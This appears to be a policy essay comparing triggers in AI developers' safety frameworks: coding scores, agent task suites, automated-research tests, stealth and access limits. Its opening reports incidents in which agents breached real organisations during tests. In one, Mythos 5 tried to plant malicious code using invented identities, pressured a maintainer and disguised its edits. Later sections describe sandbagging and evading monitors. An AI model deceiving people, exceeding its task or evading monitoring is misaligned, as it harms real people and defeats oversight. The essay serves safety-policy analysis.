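The agents' skill only partly explains the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months before the incident and concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. OpenAI had evidence of this behaviour from its own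 research environment, regardless of how the agents scored on tests.

Anthropic disclosed similar problems at the end of July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These were also cybersecurity tests, and the agents could clearly program. Human mistakes in setting up the tests exposed outsiders to the agents.

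### False identities and a software maintainer

A few days later, two independent testing organisations reported further cases, which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes. The case from AISI, one of the two, is the most useful for judging how far an agent might get by dealing with people.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the intended scope and aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

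In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code.

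The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

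Programming was still essential to the plan, because the agent wanted to plant code and an experienced maintainer would have rejected a clumsy contribution. But once it had written the code, it needed a person's approval, which technical skill could not directly secure. To seek that approval, it used research, invented identities and social pressure, and changed its story when questioned. Without writing any code, an agent could use the same abilities to get an accounts department to approve a payment.

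AISI advises caution about the agent's intentions. It is not yet sure when the agent understood that its targets were real, and in a number of runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The error cannot be the whole explanation, because in other runs an agent behaved this way with all the information it needed. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people, because AISI had assumed that a model with alignment training would not need to be told.

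The agents also helped one another. One left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so they didn't have to complete the accounts stage themselves. A test that starts each agent from nothing would not capture this advantage.

### Would a coding trigger already have fired?

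The answer depends on which coding threshold is used. Until February 2026, Anthropic used a checkpoint set at software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. Models would have reached a checkpoint like that well before July. Mythos 5 had the best coding score in R&D World's comparison, and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first on another coding index, so both would have met any version of that checkpoint.

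The thresholds for automated AI research would probably not have been met. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model than Sol, below its High level for self-improvement. Anthropic appears to have judged Mythos 5 to be below its own threshold too, since it cleared Claude Sonnet 5 by showing that Sonnet 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. Agents could therefore break into companies and deceive strangers before they could replace a research team.

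| Incident | Skills that mattered most | Access and safeguards | Old 2–8 hour coding checkpoint | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking | Restricted network, refusals reduced, filters off | Fired | Probably not |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Hacking | Misconfigured tests | Fired | Probably not |
| AISI's runs | Hacking, planning, deceiving people | Open internet, filters off | Fired | Probably not |

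"Fired" here means that the models were good enough to pass the checkpoint. Anthropic had already dropped it, and OpenAI never had an equivalent. It is also unclear whether the checkpoint would have helped. Reaching it committed Anthropic to test more thoroughly for automated research and to prepare better protection for the weights. But nobody stole any weights, and the incidents happened during tests, so more testing under the same conditions would have given the agents more opportunities to cause similar incidents.

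The developers also already knew that these models could be dangerous at hacking, which is why they had built the filters. In the tests at OpenAI and AISI, the evaluators removed the filters to find out what the models could do. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It detected the problem through general security monitoring because it had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. Its remedies are tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks on the tasks, none of which depends on measuring programming skill more accurately.

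### Do services remove the need to program?

Every agent known to have caused serious trouble was a strong programmer, but all of them were taking hacking tests. Such tests can only reveal dangerous hackers, so these incidents don't show whether programming skill is a good warning sign for agents that manage property or buy supplies.

AISI's other five models accounted for 44 of the 122 runs and took none of the 19 actions. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the other models had overstepped at that rate, 44 runs without an incident would have been extremely unlikely, so they were probably less inclined than Mythos 5 to behave this way, or less able to. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in only one of its 35 runs. At that rate, there would be about a 28% chance of no incidents in 44 runs, so the other models might be no different from Sol. These calculations treat the runs as independent,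 which is not quite right when agents were reusing one another's accounts. They also don't show whether any difference came from programming skill, persistence or a willingness to deceive.

The replication tests are better evidence, because they cover work other than hacking. They suggest that services have removed much of the need to program in the early stages, but that the later stages still require technical work. A developer can reasonably expect that an agent must program well to move its own weights between machines and keep them running, so a low coding score is evidence that it could not do this.

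That expectation is much weaker for an agent that runs on a hosted model. Such an agent can pay for services that handle most of the technical work, so its survival depends on getting income, an identity and suppliers. It could plausibly survive without much programming, but this is unproven, and no published test appears to have followed an agent of this kind through all the stages. The identity check was a serious obstacle when AISI last reported on it.

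An agent that can survive may still be unable to do serious harm. For the fifty thousand fraudulent copies of the holiday-flat agent to cause $10 billion in damage, the lower of Karnofsky's two figures, each copy would have to steal $200,000. With deposits of $2,000, that means a hundred victims per copy and five million in all. Banks and booking sites would notice long before then, so the agents would have to keep changing their accounts and methods. Doing this at such a scale would take far more skill than the original agent has, though not necessarily more programming skill.

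Access can increase the potential harm much more quickly. An agent that approves payments for a large bank could cause harm without finding victims, opening accounts or having to keep running outside its owner's control. The damage it could do in an afternoon depends mainly on its payment limit and on whether anyone has to countersign.

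## What other triggers are possible, and what would each catch or miss?

A trigger can be based on a coding score, results on broader agent tasks, the automation of AI research, signs of stealth, or the access people have given a system. Each would miss some dangerous systems that another would catch. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tried several of these triggers, so there are existing policies to compare.

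### A coding score

Magic, a company that builds coding models, has the most straightforward coding trigger. Its AGI Readiness Policy, as quoted by METR, applies the trigger when a model scores above 50% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark at the end of a training run. Magic must then add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If adequate tests aren't ready by then, Magic halts development until they are. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* describes the benchmark as 1,055 competitive programming problems. A model solves one by writing a program that produces the right output on a set of test cases.

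The score is only a checkpoint, and the dangers Magic has in mind extend well beyond programming to cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication and possibly biological weapons. Its replication threshold describes a model that keeps itself running through cybercrime and spends the proceeds on copies of itself. In November 2024, METR listed replication among the dangers for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all gave example tests. By December 2025, Magic's policy, which had the narrowest trigger, was the only one of twelve that METR listed as covering replication by name.

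Magic's rule has the usual advantages of a narrow trigger. A computer can score the whole benchmark, so the company can rerun it after every training run, and others who run it should get nearly the same result. The company can set the threshold far below any dangerous level, which leaves time to prepare. Nobody has to decide whether the model seems worrying. A company that sells coding models also has a strong reason not to hold its scores down, because customers look at them.

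The main objection to a fixed score is that it goes out of date. The top score in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) is 90.52%, for Claude Fable 5.1, with Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about a point behind. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated, so it has stopped running it on new models. Stanford AIMS Lab lists it as not saturated, but either way, a trigger set at 50% now fires for any leading model and doesn't help in choosing which ones to examine.

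Whether a trigger fires also depends on which coding test the developer picks. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model scored 87.7% on a version of LiveCodeBench and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, where models repair real software. A trigger set at 60% would fire on the first test but not the second. The model was within three points of the top score Vals AI lists for LiveCodeBench, but more than 27 points behind Claude Mythos 5's 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. These gaps are approximate because the testing conditions differed.

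A defender of Magic's rule could reply that it only has to be triggered once, because Magic must then run the full tests. A developer that wants a continuing trigger can switch to harder problems. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* describes one such set, LiveCodeBench Pro, on which the leading models of June 2025 solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools. But 50% on a harder test means something different, so somebody has to choose a new threshold, and that person may work for the company that would have to pay for the safeguards.

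METR still listed Magic's policy in December 2025. It is unclear whether Magic has changed it since.

### A suite of wider agent tasks

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's later document, comes closer to measuring agent ability in general. The February version appears to be the latest, and Microsoft promises to consider improvements at least once a year. Its "advanced autonomy" scale has four levels. A model can reach High through either several days of generalist work or expert coding. At Critical, it can automate all AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

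The two lower levels rely more on programming. The only tasks Microsoft names there are software engineering tasks, lasting under an hour at Low and a few hours at Medium. A Medium model also needs a person to step in when something complicated goes wrong or its surroundings change. This need for human help is useful for judging any kind of agent, because an agent that runs a business alone will meet unexpected problems whether or not it writes code.

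Before running detailed tests, Microsoft screens its most advanced models with benchmarks for six general abilities, including software engineering and "autonomy, planning, and tool use." It does this several times during development and at least every six months. Microsoft does not say whether an outstanding result in one ability is enough to prompt the detailed tests, which would matter for a model that is good with services but poor at code.

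Microsoft's screening rules address saturation by requiring that the best models typically score below 70% on a benchmark. LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Pro and the older desktop test OSWorld-Verified would fail this condition today. OSWorld 2.0 would pass because the best agent finished about 42% of its long office tasks.

Microsoft also wants its benchmarks to measure advanced general abilities and rules out "application-oriented" ones, such as predicting financial markets. This rule could exclude some of the most relevant tests. For example, it might exclude running a simulated vending business, which resembles the work of an agent with a payment account. Microsoft does intend to move its screening towards more direct tests of the dangerous capabilities.

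The main argument for a broad suite is that it covers more abilities. A model that programs badly can still score highly if it handles accounts, plans and people well. A broad suite is also harder to saturate or train for. Training a model on one kind of puzzle can make its score mean little, but training it to book travel, reconcile accounts and settle complaints comes close to teaching the general ability the suite is supposed to measure.

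A broad suite takes a lot of work to check, though. At about 1.6 hours a task, having two people check all 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 would have taken roughly 350 hours (108 × 1.6 × 2) before anyone tested a model. A broad suite also produces more false alarms. Most customers want products that can do several days of competent generalist work, so the trigger may fire for nearly every good product without pointing to a particular danger.

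One option is to test broad ability through a specific crime. Meta's framework, in the version METR quotes, describes a scenario in which a model automates whole scams. The model wins the victims' trust, evades the defences of the services it uses, coordinates across several platforms and moves the money, all for much less than criminals charge for such work. Of the thresholds METR quotes, this is the closest match for the fifty thousand copies of the holiday-flat agent. Meta classes it under cybersecurity, but most of the work is dealing with people and services. The scenario covers a wide range of skills but only one kind of harm, so it should cause fewer false alarms than a general office test, though it would miss a dangerous agent that did something other than fraud.

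### Automated research, tested or measured

Amazon has a threshold for automated AI research but none for general autonomy. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks, for instance by speeding up work on weapons or hacking. The threshold was still in use in January 2026, when *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported that Nova 2.0 Lite was below it.

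This design is also narrow, but unlike a coding score, it includes a specific route to harm. Whether programming is dangerous depends on what the programs are for. In Amazon's route, automated research leads to better models, and those lead to weapons or cyberattacks. Having a specific route makes it easier to say what evidence would count and what the safeguards should prevent.

Amazon's threshold is very high. A model that did 95% of the research while people did the rest would not be "fully automating" it. The safeguards don't suit the danger particularly well either. Amazon promises not to release a model above the threshold until it has stopped users from drawing out the dangerous capability and protected the weights. But a model could automate AI research inside Amazon without being released. METR counts Amazon among the nine developers with conditions for halting deployment, but not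 among the eight with conditions for halting development.

The January assessment also shows how a framework built around other dangers can miss risks specific to an agent. Krishna and colleagues note that a custom version of the same model powers Nova Act, Amazon's agent for operating web browsers, and treat their results as indicative for that product. They tested for weapons, hacking and automated AI research, none of which directly covers what a browser agent might do with a customer's accounts.

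METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) sets a much lower threshold. METR wrote it to show developers what a framework might look like, without presenting it as ideal. A model reaches the AI research level if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. The first condition tests ability, and a developer can run that test before anyone uses the model. The second measures outcomes and would catch a model that helped mostly by suggesting better experiments.

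Outcome measures, like OpenAI's lagging indicator, reach their trigger late. A developer that compares its progress every six months would need a year to confirm a change with a second result.

METR's second condition suffers less from this problem than the measures of overall progress that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use. Within weeks, a company could randomly assign similar research tasks to be done with or without the model and compare how long they take. This would give an earlier answer but measure progress less directly, since faster researchers do not always mean faster progress.

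METR also tailors the safeguards to internal use. Before staff use a model at this level, the developer would limit the model's affordances, oversee its changes to code and data, and argue that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration. Both a governance board and an outside organisation would have to approve that argument. METR (2025) included a section on risk reports for internal use when it revised the example in November.

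### Stealth and situational awareness

A stealth trigger is met when a model could get around the people and software monitoring it. Google DeepMind's tracked level is a trigger of this kind. The best argument for it is that a stealthy model makes the other triggers unreliable. Such a model could deliberately underperform on a coding test, behave well when it recognised an agent test as a simulation, or slant the records a company uses to measure its own progress.

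METR proposes a related level for sabotage, which a model would reach if it could, for example, weaken security in order to escape, corrupt important safety research or defeat monitoring. METR keeps this level separate from automated research because the two may require different abilities. It also suggests that strategic sabotage probably requires high reliability on long projects. If a developer tested for that reliability using METR's existing tasks, which are almost entirely technical, it would again be judging a model largely by programming.

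xAI, which makes the Grok models, measures dishonesty instead. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, xAI uses a benchmark called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The company accepts a dishonesty rate below one in two. A model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would therefore pass. The benchmark also measures what a model tends to do, so a model could give honest answers throughout and still be very good at deception.

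A model good enough at stealth to be a concern might hide its ability in any stealth test. Testers can partly address this by telling the model to evade a monitor, as OpenAI did with Astra. Evading the monitor shows that the model has the ability, but getting caught is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may not have tried its hardest.

A stealth trigger also misses agents that nobody is watching, such as the holiday-flat agent. These agents do not need to hide, so a harder stealth test would not catch them either.

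### Access and reliance

In the passages METR quotes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories promise to run quick tests at suitable "trigger points", which they can define by time, computing power, user access or affordances, among other things. Connecting a model to payment accounts could therefore be enough to prompt a new test, even if the model had not changed. Companies can sign the code to show how they comply with the EU's AI law, and Microsoft and OpenAI both published frameworks in 2026 that take account of it.

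Under the Code, access can prompt a test, but it cannot define a level of risk, or "tier", on its own. Signatories must define tiers by a model's capabilities, and may add its tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures, which might include access.

METR's example framework, which draws mainly on the Code, lists the capabilities and affordances a developer would consider when choosing which risks to analyse. The capabilities include persuasion, autonomy, self-replication, deception, tool use, automating AI research and offensive hacking, but not ordinary programming. The affordances include tools, the number of users, interactions with other AI systems and lack of oversight, so a developer following the list would have to consider whether anyone was watching the holiday-flat agent.

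NVIDIA, which develops AI models as well as chips, bases its risk categories on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, according to METR's summary. Microsoft repeats its detailed assessment when a released model's risks change materially, for instance because customers can now fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes).

The case for an access trigger is that a system's access limits how much damage it can do, and people can change that access quickly. The trigger also suggests a remedy, such as a lower spending limit.

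A trigger based on access could raise false alarms, because plenty of ordinary software has wide access. A payroll system may move millions every month, and nobody considers it dangerous. A developer could reduce false alarms by counting only large powers that nobody reviews, but it would then need to know which powers its customers review.

The total across all copies is harder still to establish. Suppose a thousand companies each let their copy of an agent spend $2 million a day without approval. Their combined exposure is $2 billion a day, and a flaw in the shared model could affect them all at once. The developer may know how many customers it has, but only the customers know their spending limits. If the developer has published the weights, it may not even know who is running the model.

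Developers could share the duty with users. For a model capable of sabotage, METR suggests that the developer work with outside users in high-stakes settings, such as critical infrastructure and the military, before release. That seems manageable for a few hundred large customers but would be much harder for millions of small ones.

### Who can check the result

Coding scores are the easiest to verify. Vals AI could publish LiveCodeBench results without relying on the companies' figures. Outsiders can also run agent suites on released models, but the results depend more on the tools they give the model, and simulated banks and websites take effort to maintain.

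Checking a model's research ability usually requires the developer's cooperation. Krishna and colleagues name METR as the independent auditor for Amazon's AI research tests. They say the auditors review the results, the scoring rules and the notes on safety judgements. This can expose a badly marked test but may not reveal what the model would have done on a different one. Measured acceleration is harder to check because the evidence is in the company's private research records. Someone testing for stealth would want a version of the model with fewer restrictions, plus details of the monitoring it is supposed to evade.

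Access leaves records, such as permissions, spending limits and approval rules, so in principle an auditor could check it more easily than an ability. But those records belong to many different organisations. Inside an AI company they are all in one place, and the law has begun to require some reporting on internal use. California's Senate Bill 53, in the text METR quotes, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The company makes that assessment itself, and the state does not receive the records behind it.

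### Four invented systems

Four cases make the differences easier to see. The *sealed coder* writes excellent software on an isolated computer, and an engineer reads everything before using it. The *buyer* orders stock for a thousand wholesalers, each of which lets it spend up to $2 million a day without approval. It deals well with suppliers but is a mediocre programmer. The *lab agent* is good at both kinds of work and can change an AI company's training code and security settings. The *payment releaser* is an old, weak model that reads payment instructions at a large bank and releases the ones that look correct.

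| | Sealed coder | Buyer | Lab agent | Payment releaser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score (out of 100) | 85 | 45 | 90 | 15 |
| Agent score (out of 100) | 45 | 75 | 85 | 20 |
| Eight-hour machine learning projects completed | 20% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Effect on the pace of AI progress | None | None | 1.5 times | None |
| Could evade basic monitoring | No | No | Cannot rule it out | No |
| Access without approval | None | $2 billion a day in total | Training code and security | $30 billion a day |

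Suppose the coding and agent triggers each fire at 60. The research test fires when a model completes half of the eight-hour projects, and the outcome measure fires when AI progress doubles in speed. The stealth trigger fires if the developer cannot rule out evasion. The access trigger fires if all copies of a system together can, without a person's approval, move more than $1 billion a day or alter the training or security of AI models.

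| Trigger | Sealed coder | Buyer | Lab agent | Payment releaser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | Fires | No | Fires | No |
| Wider agent tasks | No | Fires | Fires | No |
| Research test | No | No | Fires | No |
| Measured acceleration | No | No | No | No |
| Stealth | No | No | Fires | No |
| Access and reliance | No | Fires | Fires | Fires |

The coding trigger fires for the sealed coder, which can do very little harm where it is. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on which safeguard the trigger calls for. Tighter security for the weights would be sensible, because a thief could connect the model to anything. Requiring human approval of its actions would add nothing, because an engineer already reads all its work.

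For the lab agent, nearly every trigger fires except the outcome measure. The agent has sped up progress by half, which is a great deal, but a trigger set at a doubling of the pace would not fire even while the agent helped to build its successor, so the research test gives the earlier warning here.

A weak model that releases payments for a bank would not trigger any test of ability, yet it might mistake a forged instruction for a real one and release an enormous sum. Making the tests more sensitive would only give the developer many warnings about other weak models. The developer may have done nothing wrong, and the bank has to provide the safeguard by adding a second check on large payments.

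The example makes the access trigger look better than it would in practice, because three of the four systems have dangerous access by design. In real deployments, many systems with wide access would be doing routine work under good supervision, so an access trigger that ignored supervision would flag many harmless systems.

### Firing on either measure

A developer can combine triggers so that a high result on either one is enough. Microsoft's High level already combines generalist work and coding this way, and METR's research level combines a test and an outcome measure. A rule that fires on either a coding score or an agent score of 60 would catch both the buyer and the lab agent. It would also fire for the sealed coder and still miss the payment releaser.

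Suppose each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models and misses 30% of dangerous ones, and the tests' errors are independent. The alternatives' error rates then compare as follows.

| Rule | Safe models wrongly flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 10% | 30% |
| Either test | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 0.3² = 9% |
| Both tests | 0.1² = 1% | 1 − 0.7² = 51% |

The "either" rule cuts misses by more than two-thirds but nearly doubles false alarms. That is probably worthwhile if a false alarm means a few more weeks of testing, but not if it means halting development.

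Real tests do not make independent errors. If two tests always made the same mistakes, both combined rules would perform like a single test. The benefit of combining tests therefore depends on choosing ones that fail for different reasons. An agent suite that a model can mostly solve by writing scripts adds little to a coding benchmark, even if the tasks look like office work.

When the combined rule fires, that alone does not show which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's single autonomy scale of 2023 had the same weakness, because its rating did not show which danger was present. Microsoft's High level leads to "further review and mitigations" whichever condition a model meets. A developer could keep the benefit of the combined rule by recording which test fired and attaching different safeguards to each. The sealed coder would then get better protection for its weights, and the buyer would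 get spending limits.

### Coding as a checkpoint only

The other way to combine them is in sequence, with a low-effort coding test as the checkpoint and more demanding agent tests to decide whether the threshold applies. In a template for developers well behind the frontier, METR recommends a broadly similar approach, with low-effort tests at first and thorough ones once a model is no longer far behind the most capable or hazardous models. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, saves effort by comparing models. Under a rule quoted by METR, G42 presumes a model is safe on a given danger if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below the threshold.

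In the four-system example, everything depends on where the checkpoint sits.

| Rule | Sealed coder | Buyer | Lab agent | Payment releaser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding or agent score of 60 | Fires | Fires | Fires | No |
| Checkpoint at 60, then agent tests | Tested, does not fire | Not tested, missed | Fires | Not tested |
| Checkpoint at 40, then agent tests | Tested, does not fire | Fires | Fires | Not tested |

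With the checkpoint at either level, the sealed coder no longer triggers a false alarm. But at 60, the buyer is exempt from the only ability test that would have caught it. Lowering the checkpoint to 40 would catch the buyer, but it would also mean testing three out of four systems, and a buyer that programmed slightly worse would still be missed.

Using a coding test to decide which models get the full set of agent tests can save a lot of money. Suppose a company trains 20 models a year. The coding test costs $2,000 per model and the agent tests cost $200,000. Running the agent tests on every model would cost $4 million. If only eight models score high enough on the coding test to need them, the total would be about $1.6 million (20 × $2,000 + 8 × $200,000).

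Whether the company should exempt these models to save money depends on how strongly agent ability correlates with coding ability. In the earlier calculation, a weak programmer had a 0.04% chance of dangerous agent ability if the correlation was 0.9 and about a 5% chance if it was 0.6. If all twelve exempted models were weak programmers of that kind, the company would expect to miss one dangerous model in about two centuries at a correlation of 0.9, but roughly one every 20 months at 0.6. In the second case, $2.4 million would look like a small price for avoiding those misses.

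The Code's trigger points could repair the checkpoint without testing everything. A developer could run the agent tests either if a model passes the coding test or if someone proposes to give it payment rights, let it run unattended or connect it to many customers. The buyer would then get the agent tests because of its accounts, whatever its coding score, and would reach the threshold.

The payment releaser would also face them and would fail badly. If the threshold depends only on ability, the releaser would fall below it and be cleared for work in which it can release $30 billion a day. The developer or the bank would need a separate rule to limit its access, such as requiring a second approval for any payment above a fixed amount.
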